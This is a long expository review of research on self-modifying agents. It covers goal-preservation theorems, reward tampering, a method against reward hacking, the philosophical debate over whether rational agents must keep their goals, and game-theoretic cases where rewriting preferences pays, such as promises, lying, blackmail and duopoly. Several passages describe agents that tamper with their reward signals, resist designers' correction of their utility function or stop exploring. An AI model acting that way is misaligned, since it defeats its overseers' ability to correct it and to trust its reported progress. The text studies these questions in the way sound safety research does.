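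The theorem also needs an optimal policy to start from. One exists in this model because discounting makes the distant future matter very little. With γ at 0.9, for example, everything from step 51 onwards can change the total by only about 0.05. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this part of the theory to a generalisation of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that can pursue almost any task. It proves that optimal policies exist for any continuous utility function, roughly one for which sufficiently distant events make arbitrarily little difference. The result does not address whether such agents would modify themselves.

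An agent that keeps its utility function may still tamper with the information the function uses, just as Omohundro's chess robot could raise its count of wins without playing. If the chess player could make the program report a win at every step, this would score 10 under its original function, which counts reported rewards, while playing honestly would score 6. A realistic player would therefore keep its goal and stop playing chess. Everitt and colleagues state that their result does not rule out such tampering.

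They also don't present realistic agents as safe in every respect, since such an agent would resist designers who tried to correct its utility function, and might stop itself from learning a new one. Designers often make learning agents explore by occasionally trying random actions, so that they don't get stuck with wrong beliefs about the world. A realistic agent might also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because random actions usually lower expected utility.

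### Reward functions that change

In the 2016 model, only the agent can change its utility function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) also allow the agent's user to change it. They treat the reward function as part of the environment, which means that actions can affect it. The reward function is a program that converts information about the world into the reward the agent maximises.

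The main example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The reward function changes to the intended setting if the agent passes the user, who stands on its route. The agent can also walk around the user, or step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The outcome depends on how the agent plans.

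| Agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By whatever reward function will be in place at each step | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Realistic | By its present reward function, foreseeing how changes to it will affect its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| "TI-ignoring" | By its present reward function, as if that function would control all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
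| Direct learning | By the reward function the user intends, with the user's input as evidence of what that is | Goes straight to the user if it knows the user is trustworthy, then collects diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues rename realistic agents "TI-considering". "TI" stands for time inconsistency, here meaning that the agent's plans can change when its reward function does. The TI-ignoring agent makes essentially the same calculation as the ignorant agent of 2016, but its indifference to changes is now an advantage, because the user can correct it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

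One way to find out which agents have an incentive to tamper is to draw diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have a reason to influence its reward function only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through the reward function, to the reward it is now maximising. A realistic agent has such a chain, because its action affects its next reward function, which affects its next action, which affects the world, which its present reward function evaluates. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its new reward function did not affect its later actions, which breaks the chain. Such a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

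The diagrams also clarify the 2016 theorem's assumption that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utilities depend on which modifications it has made. Everitt and colleagues divide this assumption into three conditions. If all three hold, a realistic agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

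It must also carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, the agent might modify its reward function to see whether the user's reaction reveals something useful.

The theorem requires that rewards depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent will have. Gallow's Sia does not meet this condition, because she may care for its own sake about whether her desires change. His result that she might prefer to change them is therefore compatible with the theorem.

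How an existing learning algorithm handles changes to its reward function may depend on details that its designers chose for other reasons. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may behave like realistic agents. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will take the best next action, may behave like TI-ignoring agents.

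### Protecting the inputs

Hibbard (2012) proposed stopping agents from tampering with their inputs by having them calculate utility from their learned model of the world instead of from their latest observations. In one of his examples, a switch stays on or off for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position. It can watch the switch through a sensor, or it can make the sensor show any reading it chooses.

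An agent that watches the switch is certain to be right on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the other, so it averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it controls the sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. Since its utility depends on the switch itself, it leaves the sensor alone. Hibbard supports his proposal with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He notes that an agent in a fully predictable world would stop needing accurate observations once it had learned how that world worked.

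If an agent's utility is based on a learned model, keeping the utility function unchanged fixes the agent's preferences only if the parts of the model it refers to keep their meaning. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that a switch is on as (0.9, 0.1), and the agent's reward function favours a high first number. An updated model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If nobody adjusts the reward function, the agent will then try to turn the switch off. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may therefore want to preserve its model, or to make sure that any update to the model comes with a matching update to the reward function.

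### Agents that make mistakes

Hibbard's proposition and Theorem 16 concern agents that choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that self-modification can harm agents that do not. They consider agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. Self-modification may make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that starts with the right values may gradually lose them. For illustration, an agent that lost 1% of its performance with each rewrite would have about 37% left after a hundred rewrites. Theorem 16 avoids this decline because its proof relies on each policy choosing perfectly and selecting a next policy that does the same, so the proof no longer holds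 after a single error.

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows that a self-modifying learner can be sure that what it learns from a limited sample will apply to new cases, whatever process generates the data, only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the models its rewrites could lead it to use. More complex models can fit more accidental patterns, so the learner needs more data to rule those patterns out, and without a limit no finite amount of data is enough. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* applies this to human oversight. A rewrite that raises an agent's expected utility can also leave it unable to learn from a finite number of corrections. The 2016 theorem takes the agent's beliefs as given, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's conclusion for a while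 and then lose the ability to find out which actions serve its goal.

Real agents also can't look ahead as far as the theorems require, or work out what they would do with more computing power than they have. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) describes an agent that learns a model of itself and its environment and uses it to estimate the value of each possible next action. He considers a version that would serve human values as of a particular date, with a built-in rule that regularly moved the date forward. He warns that this agent might delete the rule, because it would choose its actions by the values of the date currently set. He prefers a version that gives no value to actions that make people easier to please. But he finds it hard to imagine a proof that a learned model would prevent such actions, and suggests that we may have to rely on statistical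 confidence in the agent's safety instead.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds a version of the realistic agent's test to working learning algorithms to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns more reward while doing worse at the intended task. The method treats each new experience as a possible modification of the agent. It trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without, and scores both using the agent's present estimate of value. The agent discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. If the scores are equal, the agent accepts the experience, as Schmidhuber's relaxed rule also allows.

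In one test, an agent was supposed to move a box up, but a cell at the bottom of the grid mistakenly gave a reward of +5 each time the agent pressed it. An ordinary learner pressed it repeatedly and moved the box down. The agent using the new method rejected the experiences that would lead to this behaviour. When the experimenters changed the layout so that collecting the +5 no longer interfered with moving the box up, the agent accepted every experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents using the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

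Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimates of true performance are never wrong by more than ε, it will reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε. For example, suppose ε is 5, and learning from an experience would reduce true performance from 100 to 88. The agent would score the copy without the experience at 95 or more and the copy with it at 93 or less, so it would reject the experience. If true performance would fall only to 92, the copy without the experience could score 95 and the copy with it 97, so the agent might accept. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up over many decisions.

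The experimenters built this test into the agents, so the results do not show whether agents would develop such a test themselves. The agents also had a lot of help meeting the theorem's conditions. Before the experiments began, they trained on experiences free of reward hacking, and they could not have told hacking from real progress without this training. In most of the experiments, they used the true rules of the environment to predict the results of their actions. In one grid world, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, the experimenters gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket could not distort.

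## Is it irrational to give up a goal?

The theorems about self-modification predict what agents of particular designs will do. Bostrom made a broader claim, that agents with a wide range of final goals will protect those goals because doing so helps to achieve them. Southan, Ward and Semler reject this claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). They grant that an agent that keeps a goal is usually more likely to achieve it, but deny that an agent that drops a goal has reasoned badly about means.

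Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice that a friend offers her. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she didn't fail to eat any while she had the goal. By the time she turns down the slice on Tuesday, eating cake is no longer her goal. Southan and his co-authors conclude that Ronya never fails to take a means required by a goal she has at the time. They call this the timing problem.

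### Means and ends

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends based on reasons. A collector who drives 200 miles to pick up a rare bottle top is means-rational if driving is a sensible way to get it. Whether rare bottle tops are worth having is a question of ends-rationality.

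The timing problem concerns only means-rationality. Bostrom's claim is meant to cover agents with nearly any final goal, including goals nobody has a good reason to pursue, so its defenders can't assume that an agent's goals respond to reasons.

This also rules out some familiar reasons for keeping a goal. In an online debate about the paper, Southan imagined the last human on Earth giving up the goal of having consistent values. If consistency was good for her, she has made a mistake about her own interests and left herself worse off. An AI without well-being could not make that mistake. Someone who believes that murder is wrong also has a moral reason not to become a murderer, but an agent may have no moral beliefs.

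### Complying by dropping the end

The philosopher John Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, gives the example of someone who intends to swim in a race tomorrow. She believes that she must intend to register online in order to take part, but she doesn't intend to register. Most philosophers would say that she is being irrational, but they disagree about what rationality requires of her. There are two main ways to state the requirement, where E is the end and M is the means:

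- Wide scope: rationality requires that (if you intend E and believe that this requires you to intend M, you intend M).
- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that this requires you to intend M, then rationality requires that (you intend M).

The wide-scope requirement forbids a combination of attitudes without specifying which of them to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to comply. The swimmer can decide to register, give up the race, or stop believing that she has to register.

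Some philosophers object that these options are not equally rational. If the swimmer talks herself out of believing that she must register, simply because registering is a nuisance, she is fooling herself. Giving up the race seems more reasonable. So an option can satisfy the wide-scope requirement and still be a poor response.

On the narrow-scope reading, the swimmer must intend to register as long as she intends to race. If she gives up the race, the requirement no longer applies. On both readings, then, a person who has already dropped an end doesn't have to take the means to it. This fits Ronya's situation on Tuesday, but it leaves open whether she made a mistake on Monday night.

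### Marian's button

An online critic adapted one of the paper's examples to show where the mistake might be. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose the goal and never finish the wall unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, but she doesn't press it.

The critic agrees that Marian does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer wants a blue wall. The mistake happens on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still has the goal then, and she knows she must press the button to achieve it.

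Southan, Ward and Semler call this kind of argument the "delay objection". They accept that agents must normally secure the means to their goals in advance. If the paint shop were closed on the second day, for example, Marian would have to buy enough paint on the first. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian runs out of paint, she will have a goal she can't achieve. The wall will also stay unfinished if she loses the goal, but then she won't be failing at anything she is still trying to do.

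The critic replies that an agent is means-irrational when she doesn't take a necessary means to her goal, whether or not she later fails. Suppose the swimmer never registers, but the website crashes and the organisers let everyone in. She gets to race, but she was still irrational the night before. If she had registered and a storm had cancelled the race, she would have failed without being irrational.

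The exception also has trouble with goals about what happens after one's death. Suppose a woman wants her daughter to inherit her house and knows that this requires a signed will, but never signs one. The house goes to someone else after she dies, when she no longer has any goals, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. But she clearly neglected the means to her end. A defender of the exception could answer that she never abandoned her goal, while Marian gave hers up. In that case, however, the excuse for Marian can't be just that she no longer had the goal when the failure came.

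Southan has said that timing was not the real issue. He and his co-authors changed the argument before publication but kept its name, because he worried that the journal might treat the paper as a different one if the title changed.

It also matters how Marian loses her goal. If she stops wanting a blue wall at nine in the evening, and so has no interest in the button, she never has the combination of attitudes that violates the wide-scope requirement. But if at nine she still wants a blue wall, knows that she must press the button by midnight, and doesn't intend to press it, she has that combination for the next three hours, unless keeping a goal doesn't count as a means to achieving it.

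A program that overwrites its own utility function is more like the Marian who still wants a blue wall, because it chooses the overwrite while the old function is still in place. If it selects acts for their effect on paperclips, it has to evaluate the overwrite the same way. The timing argument is more convincing for an agent whose goals change without its choosing, as people's often do.

### Three ways to count failures

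Much of the online debate was about how an agent evaluates its future. One critic distinguished realistic agents, which add up future value by their present standard, from hedonistic agents, which add it up by whatever standard they will have at each moment.

Another critic argued that the timing problem arises only for an agent that either ignores the future or doesn't judge it by its current goal. Southan said he assumed neither. On his view, giving up a goal may not satisfy anything, but it leaves none of the agent's goals unsatisfied. He suggested that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still consider failures of that goal irrelevant in a future where the agent has given it up.

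To compare these views, suppose Ronya's friends will offer her cake five times this week. If she keeps her goal, she will eat four slices and have to refuse the fifth because it contains nuts. She would refuse all five if she dropped the goal or replaced it with the goal of refusing cake.

| What Ronya counts | Keep the goal | Drop it | Replace it with refusing cake | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
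| Slices eaten, as her present goal recommends | 4 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Successes by the goal she has at the time | 4 | 0 | 5 | Replace |
| Failures of a goal she has at the time (fewer is better) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Drop or replace |

The last row comes closest to Southan's suggestion. He uses the idea only to say when an agent has failed by its own goals, and he does not claim that Ronya should drop her goal or that she will. As a rule for making decisions, it would have strange results. Ronya would give up cake for the week to avoid one failure, and she would drop any other goal she might fail to achieve.

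But the table also shows that the suggestion adds a condition to her goal. The original goal was about eating cake and didn't mention whether she would still want to eat it. If failures stop mattering once she loses the goal, then her goal is to eat any cake she is offered *for as long as she has this goal*.

People want some things only on the condition that they will still want them later. Someone who plans to have ice cream tomorrow, for example, usually wants it only if they will still feel like it. Other goals don't include this condition. Someone who wants their child to be safe wants this whether or not they will still care tomorrow, and would be horrified by a pill that stopped them caring. An agent can foresee a loss, by its current standards, from giving up the second kind of goal but not the first.

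### Does having a goal include protecting it?

Some critics thought an agent that didn't mind losing a goal would hardly have that goal. One compared such an agent to someone who tells their boss they have a goal of finishing a report but has no desire to finish it. On this view, a desire is partly a mechanism that steers an agent towards acts it expects to lead to the desired result. Such a mechanism would also steer the agent away from abandoning the desire.

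Philosophers have made similar suggestions about ordinary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of having an intention or a desire. If Marian never bought paint, picked up a brush or did anything else to get the wall painted, we would doubt that she intended to paint it.

Southan defines a goal more broadly, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and he sees no reason why having a final goal must include wanting to keep it. In his examples, an altruist, an egoist and an AI that wants to destroy buildings may relate to their goals in different ways, but someone who says that the altruist and the egoist ought to protect theirs still has to explain why. He also thinks a broad definition is safer because nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, and it may not care about things the way humans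 do.

It seems possible to have a goal without protecting it. Suppose Marian buys paint, borrows a ladder and works all day, but does nothing about the button. We could predict nearly everything she does by assuming she wants a blue wall, so it would be odd to say she has no such goal.

Yet it would be hard to make sense of her behaviour. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will steal her paint overnight, and she spends $5 on a lock to prevent it. The button is free, and if she doesn't press it, she is certain not to finish. If she cares only about whether the wall ends up blue, she has far more reason to press the button than to buy the lock. Buying the lock but not pressing the button makes sense if she cares about the wall being blue only for as long as she wants it to be, or if something else about the button bothers her.

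One critic proposed using "terminal preferences" to cover both what a goal is about, such as a blue wall, and how the agent applies it over time. On that usage, an agent that always judges by today's standard has different terminal preferences from one that judges by whatever standard it holds at the time, even if both want a blue wall today. In these terms, Southan's broad definition covers both agents, while Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments apply only to the first.

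### What rationality requires and what agents will do

Southan, posting online as Rhyss, summarised the paper as arguing that instrumental rationality "doesn't require" goal preservation. In the later debate he added that the argument does not predict what any agent will do. An agent could keep its goals for as long as it exists, even if abandoning them would not be irrational.

Bostrom's claim, however, is a prediction about what agents *will* pursue. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also describes its target as the claim that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals", and concludes that this claim is false. Showing that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals isn't enough to establish that conclusion. Most commuters take the faster of two routes to work, even if taking the slower one wouldn't be irrational. Since Southan accepts that preserving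 a goal is usually instrumentally rational, he has to allow that rational agents may tend to do it.

The argument does cast doubt on predicting goal preservation from rationality alone. If a rational agent may either keep or abandon its goal, we would also need to know something about its design to predict which it will do.

With that information, a prediction can be quite firm. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* restates the usual argument that a utility function is final in a commentary on the philosopher Totschnig. The argument starts from an agent "purely fixated" on maximising that function. Bargains aside, the prediction that such an agent would keep its function would hold even if the theory of rationality didn't require the agent to be fixated on it.

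Gallow's result about agents with random desires depends on a similar assumption, because Sia compares the outcomes by her current desires. Southan and his co-authors would allow her to make a change that those desires count against, but in Gallow's model she never chooses such a change.

In the online debate, a critic argued that there are reasons besides rationality to expect agents to preserve their goals: people tend to protect what they care about, existing AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it covers fewer agents than Bostrom and Omohundro wanted, since a superintelligence might be unlike both people and today's AIs. Whether people and trained AI systems do have such goals is an empirical question.

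He also set aside agents programmed so that they can't change their goals. Rationality plays no part in whether such an agent keeps its goals.

A rational agent may also have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, which might help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences. So even if self-preservation serves one goal, it may not serve the agent's final goals taken together. The same applies to keeping a goal. Suppose Marian wants a blue wall but cares much more about getting on with her neighbours, who hate blue. Pressing the button would help her finish the wall but might start a feud. If we judge by everything she wants on the first day, leaving the button alone could be the rational choice, even if the critic is right about means-rationality.

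### Reasons to change one's ends

In that last example, Marian gives up one aim for the sake of another. An ends-rational agent could also give up an aim because it no longer sees any reason to pursue it. Suppose Marian asks what is good about a blue wall and can't find an answer. She could then conclude that she should stop painting, even without a stronger competing goal.

Having a goal may not give an agent a reason to pursue it. Joseph Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by adopting the goal of killing him. If that is right, the murderer has no reason to protect the goal either, even though protecting it would make the murder more likely. To show that an agent has a reason to keep a goal, one would have to show that the goal is worth achieving, not just that the agent has it now.

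This creates an easy route to goal change, but Southan and his co-authors deliberately don't rely on it. They assume that a superintelligence would not be ends-rational, because people who expect it to protect its goals usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The timing problem is therefore supposed to arise even for an agent that never asks whether its goals are worth having.

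The philosophers Müller and Cannon challenged the orthogonality thesis in a 2021 paper. In a forum post about it, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one of them summarises the argument they were criticising. It combines two claims, that a superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control, and that it could have almost any goal. Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" can mean two things here. If it means skill at achieving given goals, it is compatible with almost any goal. But a superintelligence is supposed to exceed humans in virtually every field, including ethics, so they infer that it could also reason about whether its goals were good.

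An agent that can reason about ethics will not necessarily act on its conclusions. A swindler may be excellent at working out what an honest person would do, and use this skill only to seem honest. A paperclip machine could likewise write a sound essay on why paperclips don't matter and then return to making them. We can expect it to stop only if we assume that its conclusions about what is worthwhile affect what it pursues.

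In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing only that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible, both as idealised agents such as AIXI and as physical ones. AIXI chooses the acts with the highest expected reward without evaluating whether the reward is worth having. Such an agent would behave the same way even if a philosopher said it wasn't fully rational.

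Supporters of fixed goals also reply that any goal an agent gives up for a reason was never final. One critic in the online debate suggested something similar about Gandhi. Gandhi may oppose murder because of a deeper principle, and hold that principle because of another, but eventually we should reach something he accepts without further justification, and he would protect that. An ends-rational agent might then have the fixed goal of doing whatever it has most reason to do, and treat its other goals as provisional.

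This may describe some agents well, but we can't make it true of all agents by definition. If we reclassify every abandoned goal as instrumental or provisional, the claim that agents keep their final goals no longer predicts anything. We need some way to tell in advance which goals are final. Southan's own example is a person who values consistency for its own sake and later decides it doesn't matter in itself. Nothing in the story suggests she was pursuing a deeper goal all along.

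We may learn more about an agent from how it treats a chance to reflect than from which goals it calls final. Suppose the paperclip machine could study philosophy for a day, and predicts that doing so would convince it to stop making paperclips. If it judges by its present goal alone, it will decline, because it would make no more paperclips after studying. But an agent that wants to pursue only what is worth pursuing has a reason to study, because if paperclips are worthless, it would want to find out and stop making them.

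## When does an agent gain by rewriting its own preferences or decision rule?

An agent that judges a rewrite by its current goal will usually refuse to give up that goal, but sometimes the rewrite would serve the goal better. Omohundro and Bostrom both list circumstances in which an agent would deliberately change its goals.

### The exceptions

One exception is a utility function that refers to itself. In Omohundro's example, an agent wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, and the best way to achieve this is to overwrite that function. He considers the case obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. Bostrom gives a more familiar example, an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. People who decide to have a child may be doing something similar. They may not like children at the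 time, but they expect to value their own child for its own sake, and that change may be part of what they want.

Both writers also mention that storing a utility function takes up memory. Suppose the paperclip machine's utility function includes a long clause about how to count paperclips made of gold. The clause has a 1% chance of ever mattering, and if it does, it will improve the machine's choices by 200 paperclips, so it is worth 2 paperclips in expectation. If the machine could use that memory to make 5 more paperclips, it should delete the clause.

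The remaining exceptions involve other agents. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the case of an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its utility function and shows the change to an opponent. Retaliating might leave the agent worse off, but an opponent who sees that it now wants to retaliate may not attack. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent may miss out on deals because potential partners don't trust it to keep its side, so it could adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments and let them verify the change. Other agents may also have preferences about what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

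In all these cases, the outcome depends on what the agent is like as well as what it does. The clause about gold takes up memory even if the machine never acts on it, and the opponent reacts to the agent's desire for retribution before the agent retaliates. The theorems on goal preservation leave out such effects. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, assume that a reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

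In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an agent cannot always get the benefits of a different utility function by keeping its own and copying the behaviour, because the best behaviour may include making the change. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. He will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts the function he demands, and the scanner would show him if it had only copied the behaviour.

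On their account, an agent usually gains from changing its utility function only if it cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe the function. An agent that quickly became the most powerful in the universe would probably leave its function alone.

An agent can even gain from its enemies' attempts to hurt it. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents and visibly rewrites itself to suffer enormous harm from the existence of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of increasing the number of paperclips.

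### Promises, lies and bargains

Suppose an agent offers Alice a reward for helping it. If she helps, the agent gains 10 and she loses 1. If the agent then gives her the reward, it loses 4 and she gains 3. Once she has helped, the agent gains nothing by giving her the reward, so it won't. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. If the agent visibly rewrites its preferences so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5, it will prefer to give her the reward and lose only 4. Alice then helps, and by its original preferences the agent gains 10 − 4 = 6 instead of nothing.

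An agent that deals with many people over time might keep its promises only to protect its reputation. But Miller and colleagues point out that reputation is weaker evidence about an agent that can rewrite itself. If it cheats one partner, it can regain the trust of future partners by modifying itself afterwards, so it has less to lose by cheating. Once everyone knows that an agent could make itself honest, they may also take its failure to do so as a sign that it plans to lie.

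Complete honesty can leave an agent worse off, however. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong will leave, one who knows that it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will raid the surrounding fields. An agent that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so if the agent keeps silent, the attacker will infer that the castle is weak. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. The honest agent loses the castle half the time, for an average loss of 50. An agent that everyone knows can lie is always raided and loses 20. It would do better not to make itself honest, unless it lost more than 50 in each raid.

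Whether an agent gains from a rewrite can also depend on whether others have made the same one. Miller and colleagues consider two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly can't bear to accept less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing. If two ordinary agents would split the money equally, and the opponent has already rewritten itself with probability *q*, then the rewrite is worth 80(1 − *q*) dollars on average, while remaining ordinary is worth 50(1 − *q*) + 20*q*. The rewrite is better only if *q* is less than 60%.

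### Blackmail

Suppose several blackmailers can each inflict a loss of 100 on an agent, and each demands 30 to refrain. An agent that believes the threat and chooses by consequences will pay, because losing 30 is better than losing 100. If the blackmailers know this, they will all threaten it, and it will lose 30 to each.

The agent could instead visibly rewrite itself never to give in. Some blackmailers might threaten it anyway, perhaps because they don't believe the rewrite is real or want to frighten other victims. If a fraction *p* of them do, and they all carry out their threats, the agent loses an average of 100*p* per blackmailer. The rewrite therefore reduces its average loss only if *p* is below 30%. For example, the loss falls from 30 to 10 if *p* is 10%, but rises to 50 if *p* is 50%.

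The threshold is higher if blackmailers don't carry out every threat. If they carry out only 60%, the average loss after the rewrite is 60*p*, so the agent gains from the rewrite as long as *p* is below 50%. The original agent would still give in, since it would lose an average of 60 by refusing. If blackmailers carried out fewer than 30% of their threats, it would refuse without any rewrite.

The agent can make itself refuse blackmail by adding a penalty of 71 for giving in and leaving the rest of its utility function unchanged. Paying 30 then counts as a loss of 101, so the agent prefers to lose 100. Whenever a blackmailer threatens it anyway, it will lose 100 when it could have lost 30, which its old self would consider a mistake. The old self accepts this because it expects such threats to be rare.

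Miller and colleagues use blackmail in the same way, without numbers. Their paper opens with a story in which a paperclip maximiser fears that someone will threaten to destroy paperclips to force it to change its goals. It gives itself enormous disutility from ever giving in, and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. Miller and colleagues add that a blackmailer can do the same by visibly rewriting itself to want to carry out its threats. A rewritten blackmailer that meets a rewritten victim will inflict the full loss of 100, so *p* depends partly on how many blackmailers have modified themselves.

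Specifying what the agent should refuse is also hard. Miller and colleagues ask how to distinguish a blackmailer from an opponent who insists on $80 out of $100, or from a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 latte without payment. An agent with too broad a rule against giving in would miss ordinary bargains. Pascal's mugging is also difficult. In this case, someone threatens an astronomically large harm that they almost certainly can't inflict. If a paperclip maximiser thinks a threat to destroy 10²⁰ paperclips has a 10⁻¹² chance of being carried out, it expects to lose 10⁸ paperclips by ignoring the threat, and would give up a great deal to avoid that. One solution they suggest is that the agent stop caring about the improbable events such threats rely on, but this could leave it exposed to real dangers that are just as improbable.

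### Two firms that choose what to want

In the blackmail case, the agent gains by rewriting itself to refuse. An agent can also gain by making itself more aggressive, as in this example from economics. Two firms, A and B, sell the same product and have no costs. If they produce *Q* units between them, the price is 12 − *Q*. Each firm knows the other's preferences but chooses its output without seeing how much the other has produced.

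If A wants only profit and expects B to make *b* units, its best output is (12 − *b*)/2. The same applies to B, so each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose A visibly rewrites itself to value sales as well as profit, treating every unit sold as worth 3 more than it brings in. Its best output, by its new standard, is (15 − *b*)/2. B still wants only profit, but it can see that A will produce more, so it cuts back. A makes 6 units and B makes 3. The price falls to 3, so B earns 9 and A earns 18, which is more than A earned when it valued only profit.

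| Extra value each firm puts on a unit sold | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0, B: 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| A: 3, B: 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| A: 3, B: 2.25 | 5.25 and 4.5 | 2.25 | 11.81 and 10.13 |
| A: 2.4, B: 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

B can do the same. Once A has made its change, B's best response is to value each unit at 2.25 more than it brings in, which raises B's profit from 9 to about 10.13 and reduces A's to 11.81. If both firms choose their preferences this way, they settle on valuing each unit at 2.4 more than it brings in, and each earns 11.52. A firm that alone went back to wanting only profit would earn less, 10.24. Each rewrite is rational for a firm seeking profit, but both firms would have earned more if neither had been able to rewrite itself.

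### How common are such gains?

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that cases like this are typical in a large class of games. In their model, players have "dispositions", such as altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status, which can lead them to try to maximise something other than their actual payoff. The degree of a disposition can be positive, negative or zero, and a player of degree zero maximises its actual payoff.

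Their main theorem states that for almost every game and almost every family of dispositions, a player gets a higher actual payoff from some nonzero degree of disposition than from none, if the other player has no disposition and can see the change. "Almost every" means, roughly, that a random draw from a rich enough set of games and dispositions has zero probability of hitting an exception.

A small disposition affects a player's payoff by changing what the player does and how others respond. The first effect is negligible because the player was already choosing the best action for its payoff, and when payoffs vary smoothly, a small change from the best action barely lowers the payoff. The second effect usually isn't negligible, because the player did not choose the other's action, and that action did not maximize the player's payoff.

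In the duopoly, suppose A adds 0.1 to the value it places on each unit. Its output rises from 4 to about 4.07. If B still made 4 units, this would reduce A's profit by about 0.004. But B cuts its output slightly, which raises A's profit by about 0.136, roughly 30 times that loss.

The theorem does not imply that every change of preference will help. If a little altruism benefits a player, a little spite will generally harm it, and vice versa. A firm that visibly undervalued each unit by 3 would make only 2 units and earn 10. An agent choosing its own preferences would therefore have to work out which direction of change is profitable and how far to go.

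Heifetz and colleagues were mainly interested in evolution rather than self-modification. They prove that if players with higher payoffs become more common over time, the population will not converge on players that simply maximise their payoffs. Nobody chooses the dispositions that survive. But they also apply their result to a player who hires a delegate with different preferences to play the game on its behalf. A self-modifying agent can deliberately do the same thing by building a successor with different preferences.

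The proof requires actions that vary continuously, such as how much to produce, and players who can still do more than they are doing. A factory running at full capacity can't produce more, even if its owner comes to value sales slightly more. Heifetz and colleagues also exclude games that are repeated forever, which typically have so many equilibria that one can't predict how others would respond to a small change in a player's preferences. The most important restriction for self-modifying agents is that the theorem assumes other players can see a player's preferences perfectly.

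### When others cannot see the change

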